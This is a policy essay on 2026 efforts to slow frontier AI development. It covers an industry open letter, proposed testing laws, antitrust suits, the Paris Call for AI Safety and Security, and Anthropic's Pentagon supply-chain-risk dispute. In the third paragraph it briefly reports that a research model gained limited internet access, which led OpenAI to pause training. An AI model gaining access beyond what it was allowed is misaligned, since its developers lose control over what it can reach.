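In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training.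 Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

These companies were asking for rules that would bind their competitors too, which suggests that they did not think they could slow down much alone without falling too far behind. They may also have wanted rules that suited them. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Competition law is another obstacle to slowing down together. The Associated Press reported in September that subscribers had sued four of the companies, alleging that their leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement.

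If America's lead over China is only a few months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up much of it. Amodei opposes a general pause. But companies have some room to slow down even without an agreement. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It remained one of the leading developers. Still, an eleven-day pause after an alarming incident is much easier to bear than months of delay with every new model.

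In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and without such limits inspectors would have little to check. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two leading states, the agreement does little to reassure either of them about the other.

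Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company's own government can also limit its room to act on its values. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military work. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a California court had found a similar designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

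Anthropic kept its restrictions and still makes some of the world's strongest models, so it could withstand the loss. The United States could probably have accepted the restrictions safely too, since it leads in AI and other American companies could supply its armed forces, but its government treated a limit on surveillance as a weakness.
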